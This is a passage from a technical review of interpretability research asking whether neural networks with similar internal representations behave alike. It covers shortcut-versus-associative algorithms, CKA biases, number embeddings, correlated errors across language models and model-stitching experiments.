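The order of the training examples alone sometimes determined which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative algorithm and the shortcut, whether or not they had been pretrained on ordinary text. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the shortcut if they started from random weights. Model size made little difference.

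Li, Guo and Andreas could also influence which algorithm models learned on the three-object task. Training first on parity alone led even pretrained Pythia models to the shortcut. Untrained models always learned the associative algorithm after training to predict the next token in artificial documents where certain shuffles tended to occur together. Training on random documents had no such effect, so the structure of the documents mattered.

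Both kinds of model were nearly perfect on sequences up to about the length they were trained on, but their accuracy fell steeply beyond that. Associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than shortcut models did. In associative models, accuracy on the arrangement and accuracy on parity fell below 98% at the same length, whereas in shortcut models accuracy on the arrangement fell below 98% at a shorter length than accuracy on parity.

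In a smaller experiment, five GPT-2 models were trained on sequences of 10 shuffles, then 25, 50 and 100. After the second stage, all five had perfect accuracy on 25 shuffles, but only the two associative models could extend their method to 50. The three shortcut models could not. A test on 25 shuffles alone would have suggested that all five had the same capability. A parity probe might have revealed the difference, but only to a researcher who already suspected that parity mattered.

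Transformers can also learn to track quantities that depend on order. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) used a task with three counters, *x*, *y* and *z*. One kind of step changes *x* by 1, and the other changes *y* by 1 and adds the current *x* to *z* or subtracts it from *z*. Four upward steps in *x* followed by four in *y* give a *z* of 16, while the reverse order gives 0. Three four-layer Transformers got all three counters right about 98% of the time over positions 17 to 100, but only about 93% at position 100.

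### Agreement on familiar inputs

*Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models with similar representations behave similarly on new inputs. The researchers trained small Transformers on an artificial language with nested structure, then compared the models' representations and their predictions on several tests of generalisation. Models with similar representations did not always make similar predictions, and the results depended on which representations were compared. The models differed in size as well as in their random starting weights, so size may explain some of the mismatch.

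*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes a related experiment on a language of 20 bracket types, nested up to ten deep, in which every closing bracket must match the most recent open one. The two-layer Transformers learned something close to an algorithm a person might write. The first layer computed how deeply nested each position was, and the second used that depth to find the most recent unmatched bracket.

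The researchers then simplified the trained models by compressing the keys and queries in the second layer. With as few as four dimensions left, a simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar sentence structures, but the two showed consistent gaps on the generalisation tests. A comparison based only on familiar sentences would therefore have missed the discarded dimensions' effect on predictions for new ones.

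### Easy features dominate the scores

Training can produce the imbalance from the earlier toy examples, where a dominant feature hid a difference in a weaker one. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Representation biases* with experiments from their 2024 paper, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained a simple network to answer two yes-or-no questions about each input. One answer was an easy, linear function of the input, and the other was a hard, highly nonlinear one. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new inputs.

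Although a single linear layer produced each answer, the easy answer explained over 50% of the variance in the layer before the readout, while the hard answer explained only about 5%.

This made RSA comparisons misleading. A network that could answer both questions looked very similar to one that could answer only the easy question, and very different from one that could answer only the hard question. Networks trained on the same hard question didn't look particularly similar to each other. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on several questions at once, those trained on hard questions looked more like networks trained on easy questions than like each other.

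The bias has at least two causes. Networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned first take up more of the variance. Training on the hard question first narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several incompatible ways. Suppose two networks are trained to detect whether exactly one of two switches is on. The first could have a unit for "only the first is on" and another for "only the second is on", then add them. The second could have units for "at least one is on" and "both are on", then subtract the latter from the former. Both networks are always right, but the first represents "both off" and "both on" identically, while the second doesn't distinguish which switch is on when only one is. Each discards information that the other keeps, so no function can turn either representation into the other.

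A different similarity measure would not easily solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases with cosine similarity, which depends less obviously on variance. Giving every direction equal weight would create a new bias, because most directions in their network's last hidden layer have no effect on its answers. The dominant features also vary between parts of a model. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* found that features of the nesting structure dominated the encoder in Transformers trained to classify bracket strings.

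### Shared number features and arithmetic

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, looked for the same problem in how language models represent numbers. A language model has a vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and in many models each whole number up to 999 is a single token. The researchers measured how strongly these vectors repeat as the numbers increase. A period of 10, for example, means that the vectors for numbers with the same last digit have something in common.

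Every model in the study had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, including Transformers, state-space models and older methods that only assign vectors to words. The same peaks appeared in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. A peak may therefore reflect little more than people writing some numbers, such as round ones, more often than others.

Fu and colleagues tested whether the embeddings contained usable information by training linear probes to recover a number's remainder after division (its last digit, when dividing by 10). They scored the probes from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect. The models had up to about 320 million parameters and were trained on the same text, except where the table shows a change.

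| Model | Change to the numbers in the training text | Peaks at 2, 5 and 10 | Probe score for the last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | None | Yes | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | None | Yes | 78 |
| LSTM | None | Yes | About 0 |
| Transformer | Taken from other documents, in order | Yes | 29 |
| Transformer | Each drawn at random, keeping overall frequencies | Yes | About 0 |

The LSTM had a stronger peak at period 10 than the Transformer, but a probe could not recover the last digit from its embeddings. Fu and colleagues prove that this can happen, using an embedding that places each number *n* on a line at

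$$e(n)=5\,(n \bmod 10)+B\left\lfloor\frac{n}{10}\right\rfloor$$

The first term depends on the last digit and the second on the digits before it. If *B* is 0.03, all numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38 and those ending in 8 lie between 40 and 43, so a linear probe can separate them. If *B* is 31, then 7, 17 and 27 lie at 35, 66 and 97, with numbers ending in other digits between them. Even the best linear probe then does little better than guessing, although the repetition at period 10 is exactly as strong.

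Fu and colleagues further trained the Transformer trained on normal text and the one trained on random numbers to add six-digit and nine-digit numbers. The first model learned both tasks much faster, even though the two shared the same peaks. Fu and colleagues suggest that the separable remainders helped, but random numbers also remove everything else a model could learn about numbers from text, such as which ones are prices or dates, so the comparison can't show which loss slowed the second model.

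A network can also learn to add without these features. Fu and colleagues trained Transformers from scratch on sums up to 999, with each number as a single token. One run suddenly began to solve sums it had not seen in training, although probes for the remainders stayed near chance. Another run with the same optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) but a different random seed never solved new sums. In nine-digit addition, each number takes up to three tokens, so the model has to add in blocks of three digits and carry between them. All the networks trained on this task learned separable remainders and reached near-perfect accuracy. Shared features therefore accompanied shared ability when the task forced the network to work in blocks, but not when the network could use other methods.

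### Similar accuracy with different representations

Conversely, networks can behave similarly yet keep dissimilar representations through long training on identical data. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained 20 pairs of small image classifiers on handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same sequence.

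Mutlu counted a pair as matched if both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Sixteen pairs met this standard within 10,000 updates. Their representational difference, defined as 1 minus the average CKA of two layers, averaged 0.139 (95% interval 0.127 to 0.153). The two networks in a pair disagreed on about 3.1% of predictions.

That disagreement is large for such accurate networks. After 10,000 updates, the two networks misclassified about 1.4% and 1.5% of test images on average, so they could disagree on at most about 2.9% of images, even if they never made a mistake on the same one. The measured disagreement was 2.7%. If it was measured on the same test images, the networks had hardly any mistakes in common.

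The representational difference didn't fade with further training. In a separate set of five pairs, it was 0.153 after 10,000 updates and 0.190 after 50,000. It also appeared when the early phases differed only in whether the digits were upright or rotated, so it doesn't depend on learning separate sets of digits.

The difference had little effect on how well new linear classifiers could recognise the digits. Mutlu froze the networks after 10,000 updates and trained the classifiers on their last hidden layers. One training order had an advantage of 0.58 percentage points with 50 labelled examples per digit, but only 0.09 points with 500.

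The representational difference of 0.139 is harder to interpret. It corresponds to an average CKA of 0.86, which is fairly high. Mutlu also did not train pairs of networks that learned the digits in the same order but saw the individual images in a different sequence. Such pairs might differ by a similar amount, in which case the order of the digits would have no special effect. Either way, networks with nearly equal accuracy had measurably different representations.

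Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied how noise in the training data affects similarity and accuracy. They trained pairs of two-layer linear networks on separate samples of data that followed the same underlying rule. Each target value was a signal plus random noise. Let SNR be the variance of the signal divided by that of the noise, and let *α* be the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions. If *α* is above 1, the correlation between what the two hidden layers learn is

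$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}$$

With twice as many examples as dimensions, the correlation is 0.5 when the SNR is 1 and 0.9 when it is 9. Umar and Laio point out that these networks have the same test error, though their representations are not equally similar. With fewer examples than dimensions, a higher SNR made the representations more similar but increased the error.

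Much of this separation comes from measuring error in absolute terms. When *α* is above 1, the error in predicting the signal depends on the noise and not on the strength of the signal. An error of the same size matters less when the signal is strong. Dividing the error by the variance of the signal gives

$$R=\frac{1}{\mathrm{SNR}\,(\alpha-1)},\qquad \rho=\frac{1}{1+R}$$

Measured this way, lower error always goes with greater similarity in these networks. Similarity was lowest, and error highest, near the point where a network has just enough freedom to fit every training example, including the noise. The same happened in image classifiers trained with some random labels.

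Another of Umar and Laio's comparisons separates representation from performance more convincingly. They trained a linear and a nonlinear network on the same data from a linear rule. The linear network had the lower error at almost every sample size, but the nonlinear network's representations were more informative, in that nearest neighbours in them predicted nearest neighbours in the linear network's representations better than the reverse. According to their theory, the linear network's representation is so limited because its hidden layer effectively stores a single number, which is all this task requires.

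### How common the gap might be

A single pair of networks can show that a gap between representation and behaviour is possible, but not how common it is in large models. The researchers chose tasks likely to expose a gap, such as one with a known shortcut or one with an easy and a hard feature. Mutlu's classifier has only about 420,000 parameters. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use either of the two shuffling algorithms to follow situations described in ordinary text.

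Large models have to do many tasks and do them efficiently, and the need for efficiency may further limit how much their representations can differ. Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it, to illustrate what is possible without that pressure. Every intermediate result is unreadable without the key, but the final answer is correct. Because the method is too slow for many practical uses, they suggest that efficiency pushes real systems towards simpler and more similar representations.

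They also offer a less favourable explanation for the similarity researchers observe between systems, in which most of it comes from easy features that almost any training would produce. If so, large models could look alike and still represent the features needed for hard tasks quite differently. If efficiency is instead the main cause, models that can do the same hard tasks should also have similar representations of the features needed for those tasks.

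## Whether released models with similar representations perform alike

Released language models with similar representations can differ widely in how well they retrieve facts from a long text. They also make many of the same mistakes, and more accurate models tend to share more mistakes. Compared with small purpose-built networks, released models provide better evidence of how often models with similar representations differ in capability in practice, but worse evidence of why they differ.

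### Sixteen models and 800 problems

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) argues that language models converge in how they represent a problem but not in how they reason about it. Usama and Chang tested 16 models from eight families, all trained to follow instructions, on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks: GSM8K (math), ARC-Challenge (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a scene). Fourteen of the models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and formed 91 pairs. They used the other two, with 70 and 72 billion, to check whether the results held at larger scale. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of the prompt and compared them using centered kernel alignment (CKA).

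They then counted how many of the 14 models solved each problem. Average CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher on the hard problems (0.645 compared with 0.584). The gap in CKA was about the same at the 70-billion-parameter scale. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models became similar by representing the world correctly.

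Math was an exception, with a lower CKA on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so the models that succeed have to work in similar ways, while a science question allows many lines of reasoning. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result and say it needs independent testing.

They also divided each model's layers at a "decision" point, the first layer where a linear probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The drop was larger than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs.

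Finally, they trained a probe to predict one model's correctness and applied it to another model, where the probe's predictions were right 66% of the time. To test whether models use this information, they removed from a model's activations the directions that its probe relied on. This changed 1.5% of answers in one version of the test and 5.5% in another. They conclude that models share information about correctness but make little use of it.

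### How well the three findings hold up

The finding about difficulty is the strongest, but it holds clearly on only two of the four benchmarks, fewer than the overall figures suggest. The gap between hard and easy problems was 0.110 in science and 0.084 on TruthfulQA, but only 0.007 on HellaSwag, and it was reversed on the fourth benchmark.

Usama and Chang repeated the comparison on four models without instruction training and found a CKA of 0.962 on the 173 problems that none of them solved and 0.827 on the 100 that all of them solved. Set size doesn't explain the gap, because small sets tend to inflate CKA and the easy set was the smaller one.

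Scoring errors are a more serious concern. Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters solved 55.0% of the problems, more than the versions with 7 billion (49.4%) and 14 billion (51.0%). The larger models may have written correct answers in a form that the scoring missed. Josef Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) describes a grader that looked for the first letter of an answer and misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. If something similar happened here, some problems were classed as "hard" only because the scoring missed correct answers.

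The high scores are difficult to interpret because untrained models also score highly. The models' average CKA was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training, and their nearest-neighbour overlap fell from 0.592 to 0.435. An untrained network has learned nothing about science or reasoning, so its similarity to other networks must come from its architecture and superficial properties of the prompts, such as length and wording. A CKA of 0.897 on hard problems is therefore not evidence that training made the models converge.

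Usama and Chang go further and describe the similarity that remains after training as a residue of shared architecture and data statistics. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the overall similarity score could have fallen even if training had replaced a similarity in how networks respond to length with a similarity in how they represent meaning.

The drop after the decision point is much less well supported. A probe can beat chance by detecting which benchmark a problem comes from or that it looks hard, and this may be possible long before the model has settled on an answer. All the activations also come from the end of the prompt. When a model works through a math problem in writing, most of the computation happens after the prompt ends, so the later layers at the last prompt token can't show how it reasons. The same paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers", which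 is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision point.

The evidence about unused information is even weaker. The transferred probe's 66% accuracy is only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Usama and Chang also don't describe how they matched the coordinates of different models, and a probe would need that matching to transfer.

The 1.5% figure comes from the only five problems that all 14 models solved. If the test covered every model, it included 70 answers, and 1.5% of those is about one changed answer. The 5.5% figure is more reliable because it comes from eight models with 60 to 100 problems each. But the test removes only information along certain linear directions, so the same information could survive in a nonlinear form.

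Even a perfect version of this test would provide little evidence about reasoning, because information that predicts whether a model will be right is different from the information it needs to find the answer. For example, a teacher may be able to tell from a pupil's hesitation that a sum will come out wrong, even though the pupil doesn't use the hesitation to work out the sum.

Only the finding about difficulty holds up, and only for some subjects. It shows that high similarity on a set of problems does not indicate that models can solve them. Usama and Chang also report that pairs of models had higher CKA on problems where their answers differed (0.951) than where they agreed (0.906). The two sets probably contained different mixtures of benchmarks, since free-form math answers can differ in more ways than multiple-choice ones. None of these results tests whether more similar pairs of models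 perform more alike.

### Three architectures trained on the same text

Chen and colleagues ran such a test on three families of models: the Transformer Pythia and the recurrent Mamba and RWKV-4. The models ranged from 70 million to about 3 billion parameters. All were trained on the same text, the Pile, with the same tokenizer, which removes two of the usual differences between released models.

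Chen and colleagues took 1,024 snippets of text and measured how much each snippet's ten nearest neighbours in one model overlapped with those in another. Overlap between models from different families rose with model size and passed 0.7, compared with about 0.01 by chance. The correlation between overlap and size ranged from 0.51 to 0.87 across the three pairs of families. Part of the rise may come from depth, because they used the best-matching pair of layers and deeper models have more pairs to choose from.

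In the retrieval test, each model had to retrieve one of the simple facts placed in up to 1,900 tokens of unrelated text. Pythia did best, Mamba second and RWKV worst in all ten comparisons between models of similar size. The main comparison used models with about 2.8 billion parameters and texts containing 16 facts, with the requested fact near the beginning. In the first run, Pythia retrieved 34.5% of the requested facts, Mamba 5% and RWKV none.

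The lead over Mamba was just short of the 30-point pass mark that Chen and colleagues had set in advance. They committed to accept the result of a repeat test with 1,000 examples instead of 200, and the lead in that test was 32.0 points, give or take 3.3. The lead was smaller with more facts (26.0 points with 32 facts and 18.7 with 64) and for models of about 1.4 billion parameters (14.0 to 15.9 points).

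The models also differed in where they made errors. The 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba retrieved 6.5% of facts from early in the text and 32.6% of those near the end, while the largest Pythia model did about equally well at both positions (44.1% and 45.2%). We would expect this if Mamba's recurrent state gradually loses old items and Pythia's attention cache keeps them.

Across 74 pairs of models from different families, greater similarity went with a larger gap in retrieval performance. The correlation was 0.48, or 0.30 after controlling for model size. This does not establish that similarity causes capabilities to differ. Judging by the numbers of pairs, they came from only 15 models, so the pairs are far from independent. Two models that both fail also have a gap of zero, which makes weak models look well matched. The result is still evidence against using similarity to predict whether two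 models retrieve equally well.

The families' scores differed, but even the best of these models missed most of the facts, so the comparison doesn't show that one family had a reliable capability the others lacked. The similarity scores came from snippets without a retrieval task, so they couldn't measure how well each model kept the facts apart in a long text.

Larger released models show a similar divide, but only between those that have attention over the whole text and those that don't. Chen and colleagues collected published scores on the long-context test RULER. Hybrids scored between 84% and 95%, and the Transformers Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B scored 93.7% and 77%. The purely recurrent xLSTM-7B scored about 20%. The models were trained differently and tested on texts of different lengths, but the scores suggest that hybrids and Transformers have become similarly good at this kind of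 retrieval.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Two models that both score 80% may fail on different questions or give the same wrong answers to the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The average was 60% for 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models agreed on wrong answers more often when both were accurate, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer, base architecture and size.

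Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right. The measure, called CAPA, therefore compares the observed agreement with what two independent models of the same accuracy would show:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}}-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

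Here *c*_obs is the probability that the two models pick the same option, and *c*_exp is the same probability for independent models. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. Independent models would both be right 64% of the time and would pick the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so *c*_exp is 0.653. If the models actually pick the same option on 80% of the questions, CAPA is 0.42.

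Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group that came from other developers. CAPA rose clearly with accuracy on both benchmarks, including in all 14 subjects of one of them.

Faulty answer keys could produce some of this trend. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have the wrong option marked as correct, and two strong models give the true answer to all 30. If each model also makes 70 independent mistakes on the other questions, both will be wrong on about five of those. They would agree on at least 30 of the 35 questions where both are marked wrong, or 86%. Two weak models that each miss half the questions are both wrong on about 250, so 30 faulty keys would affect their agreement much less. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on the hardest questions, where mislabeled answers should be most common, so faulty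 keys probably don't explain the whole trend.

Two papers find shared errors on other kinds of task. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. But the models still differed in which questions they could answer. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, while the best single model scored 90.5% and a majority vote scored 84.3%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors in rough numerical estimates, with no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families.

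Josef Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition math. All of them failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, about 2.5 times the rate predicted from how often pairs of models fail together. Seventeen is a small number, and errors in the answer keys or grading could account for some of them. The result still suggests that nearly every current approach fails on some of the same problems, and that pairwise comparisons underestimate how often this happens.

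Forecasters' errors can also be highly correlated without similar reasoning. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts of 568 events by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. But if three forecasters independently give an event a 20% chance and it happens, all three are off by 80 percentage points in the same direction, so good forecasters will have correlated errors even if they use different methods.

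*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) contains a counterexample to the trend of more accurate models making more similar errors. Across 62 tasks, errors had an average correlation of 0.90 among the eight weaker models, but only 0.12 between the two best, from the Claude and Gemini families. One pair can't overturn a trend across 130 models, but it shows that strong models don't have to fail in the same way.

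### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Models also seem to respond alike to requests that have no single right answer. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues, who described language models as an "Artificial Hivemind", reported that when 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers fell into two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. The river was the only dominant idea, appearing in 80.5% of the metaphors. The weaver appeared in 13.6%, and there were many rarer comparisons. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

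Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned the baseline in Jiang and colleagues' study, which turned answers into vectors and counted a pair as convergent if its similarity was above 0.8. The study compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, but any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and usually a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas passed the threshold. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some similarity remains after a fairer comparison. It's hard to say whether that amount is unusual without people's answers to the same prompts.

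*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) compared models released since 2023 and found that their answers to two sets of open-ended prompts have become more alike over time. A shared change in length or style could explain this trend. Answering the same prompt also makes answers similar, but that effect should be about the same every year, so it can't easily account for the increase.

### Evidence that connects representation to behaviour

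The large studies of shared errors compared only outputs, so they can't show that the models with the most similar mistakes also had the most similar representations. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) compared behaviour with internal states in eight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They repeatedly gave each model a noun and asked it to pick the two most closely related nouns from a list of 16. After 313 rounds per noun, every noun had appeared with each of the other 4,999. Two nouns counted as similar in behaviour if the model associated them with the same words.

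A model's choices about which words were related predicted how close its internal states were for words left out of the fitting, and improved on predictions from standard word vectors and from the average geometry of the other seven models. Its behaviour therefore contained information about its own geometry that the other models did not share. This is good evidence that behaviour and geometry are linked, but judging which words are related is close to measuring distances between representations. Tasks such as tracking a variable or copying a phone number depend much more on the rest of the system.

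*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025), a study of eight models answering the same questions in 20 languages, also reports some correlation between similarity in representations and similarity in answers.

### Whether shared data explains both

Language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, which could make both their representations and their mistakes similar, even if the representations don't cause the mistakes. Usama and Chang cite experiments in which overlap in training data and tasks made representations more similar.

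Mishra and colleagues found that models agreed more in languages with more Wikipedia articles, with a correlation of 0.92, which fits the idea that shared data makes models agree. The questions were translations of one another, so their content can't explain the difference. But models are also usually more accurate in languages with more text, and more accurate models tend to agree more for other reasons, so the effect of shared data remains uncertain.

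Goel and colleagues used CAPA scores to compare a Mamba model and a Transformer from the same developer with Transformers of similar accuracy from two other families.

| Pair | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 Transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama or Mistral | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Falcon3 Transformer and Llama or Mistral | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.16 to 0.17 |

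Goel and colleagues suggest that training data and later training may matter more than architecture. The scores before instruction training support this, because the two Falcon models were the most alike despite their different architectures. After instruction training, however, the Falcon Transformer was more like the other companies' Transformers than like Falcon's own Mamba model. Architecture may therefore matter more than Goel and colleagues suggest, although a single Mamba model is weak evidence. Similarity rose in every row after instruction training, perhaps because developers used similar instruction data.

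If developers choose training methods by their scores on the same benchmarks, their models could similarly become alike, particularly on those benchmarks. But models also shared errors on Colombian law and rough numerical estimates, which most developers are unlikely to target, so benchmark selection probably isn't the main cause.

Pythia, Mamba and RWKV learned from the same text but differed in retrieval, so shared data can't fully explain capability. It may better explain similar knowledge and misconceptions, which come directly from the text. A model's ability to find an item it read 1,500 tokens earlier depends more on what its architecture stores. The evidence on shared mistakes therefore doesn't contradict the retrieval results. Most of that evidence also comes from short questions, which require a fixed-size state to hold little information.

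### Why released models can't settle the cause

A Llama model and a Qwen model differ in training text, size, tokenizer, instruction training and many smaller choices, and developers often disclose only some of these. Kim and colleagues' regressions included developer, accuracy and, where known, size and base architecture, but not training data. The regressions explained between 34% and 61% of the variation in shared errors.

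Some connections between models may also be unknown. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. One could derive from the other or have learned from its outputs. In either case, a study that treated them as independently trained would overstate how much models converge on their own.

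Chen and colleagues held the training text fixed, which rules out some explanations, but the three families still differ in more than their use of attention. Chen and colleagues describe the comparison as observational and say that a causal claim needs controlled experiments.

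## Joining parts of different models

In stitching, researchers feed one network's representation into another network and check whether the second can use it. This is a more direct test than comparing released models without changing them. Stitching supplied some of the best-known evidence that separately trained networks are interchangeable, but later experiments showed that it proves much less than it first seemed to.

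### How stitching works

A researcher cuts two trained networks at a chosen layer and connects the early layers of one (the donor) to the late layers of the other (the receiver) with a small trainable map. The map is usually affine, meaning it multiplies the donor's activations by a table of weights and adds a constant. The researcher freezes both halves so training changes only the map, then compares the joined network's accuracy on new inputs with the receiver's original accuracy.

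Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, call the difference the stitching penalty. Write *B*≤ℓ for the donor up to layer ℓ, *A*>ℓ for the rest of the receiver, *S* for the set of permitted maps and *E* for the error rate. Then

$$\text{penalty}=\min_{s\in S}E\left(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ B_{\le\ell}\right)-E(A)$$

A penalty of three percentage points means that replacing the receiver's early layers costs three points of accuracy.

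Stitching gets both of the earlier toy examples right, while CKA gets them wrong. A map that rescales the coordinates joins (10*t*, *a*) to (*t*, 10*a*) with no loss, even though their CKA is very low. The CKA between (10*t*, *n*) and (10*t*, *a*) is near-perfect, but no map can recover the answer *a* from (10*t*, *n*), so a network that needs *a* can do no better than chance. Bansal and colleagues point out that adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, while a stitch can discard the noise.

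### Why success looked like shared function

The method comes from *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2015). Lenc and Vedaldi attached the early layers of other networks to the later layers of AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. The original AlexNet misclassified 43% of ImageNet test photographs. When the two parts were joined without a trained map between them, the error rose above 99%. With a map, the error depended on how the other network had been trained and on the layer at which the two were joined.

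| Cut after layer | Error with a donor trained on ImageNet | Error with a donor trained on photographs of places |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 65% |

Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first two layers hold a generic description of an image and that the fifth is more specific to the task.

Bansal and colleagues extended this to networks trained in quite different ways. When networks differed only in their initial weights, one network's early layers could replace another's with a penalty of at most 3 points. For networks trained with and without labels, the penalty was at most 5 points, although their CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. Early layers from a network trained on more data improved the weaker network that received them. Also in 2021, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues reported in *Similarity and Matching of Neural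 Network Representations* that networks with different initial weights could be joined through a single affine layer and remain accurate.

Bansal and colleagues took such results as support for what they call the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks end up with roughly the same internal representations. Their inference depends on the affine map being too weak to classify images by itself, so that the donor's layers must already do what the receiver's missing layers did. When they used an untrained donor as a control, the penalty was high, especially at later layers.

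Almudévar and Ortega prove that a stitch exists if a permitted map turns one representation exactly into the other, but they don't prove that every successful stitch uses such a map.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) reported early evidence of a problem with stitching in *Model Stitching*. They joined every ordered pair of 16 small image classifiers at every combination of layers. A late donor layer worked almost anywhere earlier in the receiver, even when the layers were far apart, although they had expected each donor layer to fit only one or two nearby receiver layers. They suggested that the stitch might be producing activations that the receiver never normally has but still classifies correctly. They measured the distance between the stitched activations and the receiver's normal ones, but the results did not settle whether this was happening.

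### Stitching networks that use different cues

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested the inference on networks trained to use different information. They started from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and coloured the backgrounds. In one version, the colour matched the digit, with every 0 on red and every 1 on green, so either cue gave the answer. They trained a "digit" network on digits with randomly coloured backgrounds, using the digits as labels, and a "colour" network on backgrounds without digits, using the colours as labels.

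They then joined the colour network's first layers to the digit network's later layers, training the map between them on images with both cues. The digit network alone classified 97.8% of these images correctly, and the joined network classified 99.9% correctly. By the usual standard, this made the two networks fully compatible.

Smith and colleagues then removed the digits from the data used for stitching too, because the colour network's early layers might still pass on a digit's shape even though the network never needed it. The receiver was now a network trained on greyscale digits, and they trained the map to send each colour to a different digit class. Accuracy was 100% at every cut, although the images contained no digits.

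They then replaced the donor with artificial activations, choosing a random vector for each class and scattering points around it. They also joined networks for entirely different tasks.

| Source of the activations | Receiver | Receiver's accuracy on its own task | Accuracy after joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour network, plain coloured images | Greyscale digit classifier | 99.0% | 100% at every cut |
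| Random clusters, 1,000 classes | ImageNet classifier | 76.1% | 4.8% at the earliest cut, 96.6% at the third, 100% after that |
| ImageNet classifier, ten classes of photograph | Birdsong classifier | 78.0% | 15.4% at the earliest cut, 88.4% at the last |

Simple algebra explains why random clusters can work. Let *m*₁ to *m*₁₀ be the centres of ten clusters, and let *p*₁ to *p*₁₀ be activations that the receiver assigns to its ten classes. If the centres are linearly independent, as random vectors in a large space almost always are, there is a matrix *T* with

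$$Tm_i=p_i\qquad\text{for every } i$$

If the clusters are tight, every point lands near its target, whatever the clusters originally represented. The stitches used in the experiments were more restricted because they applied the same map at each position in the image, but the results are consistent with this explanation. When Smith and colleagues widened the random clusters, accuracy at one cut in a digit classifier fell from 99.7% to 96.0%.

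Plain colours stay well separated even after passing through random weights, and an untrained donor stitched into the greyscale digit classifier again gave 100% accuracy on coloured images. Bansal and colleagues' control can therefore fail when the classes are easy to separate.

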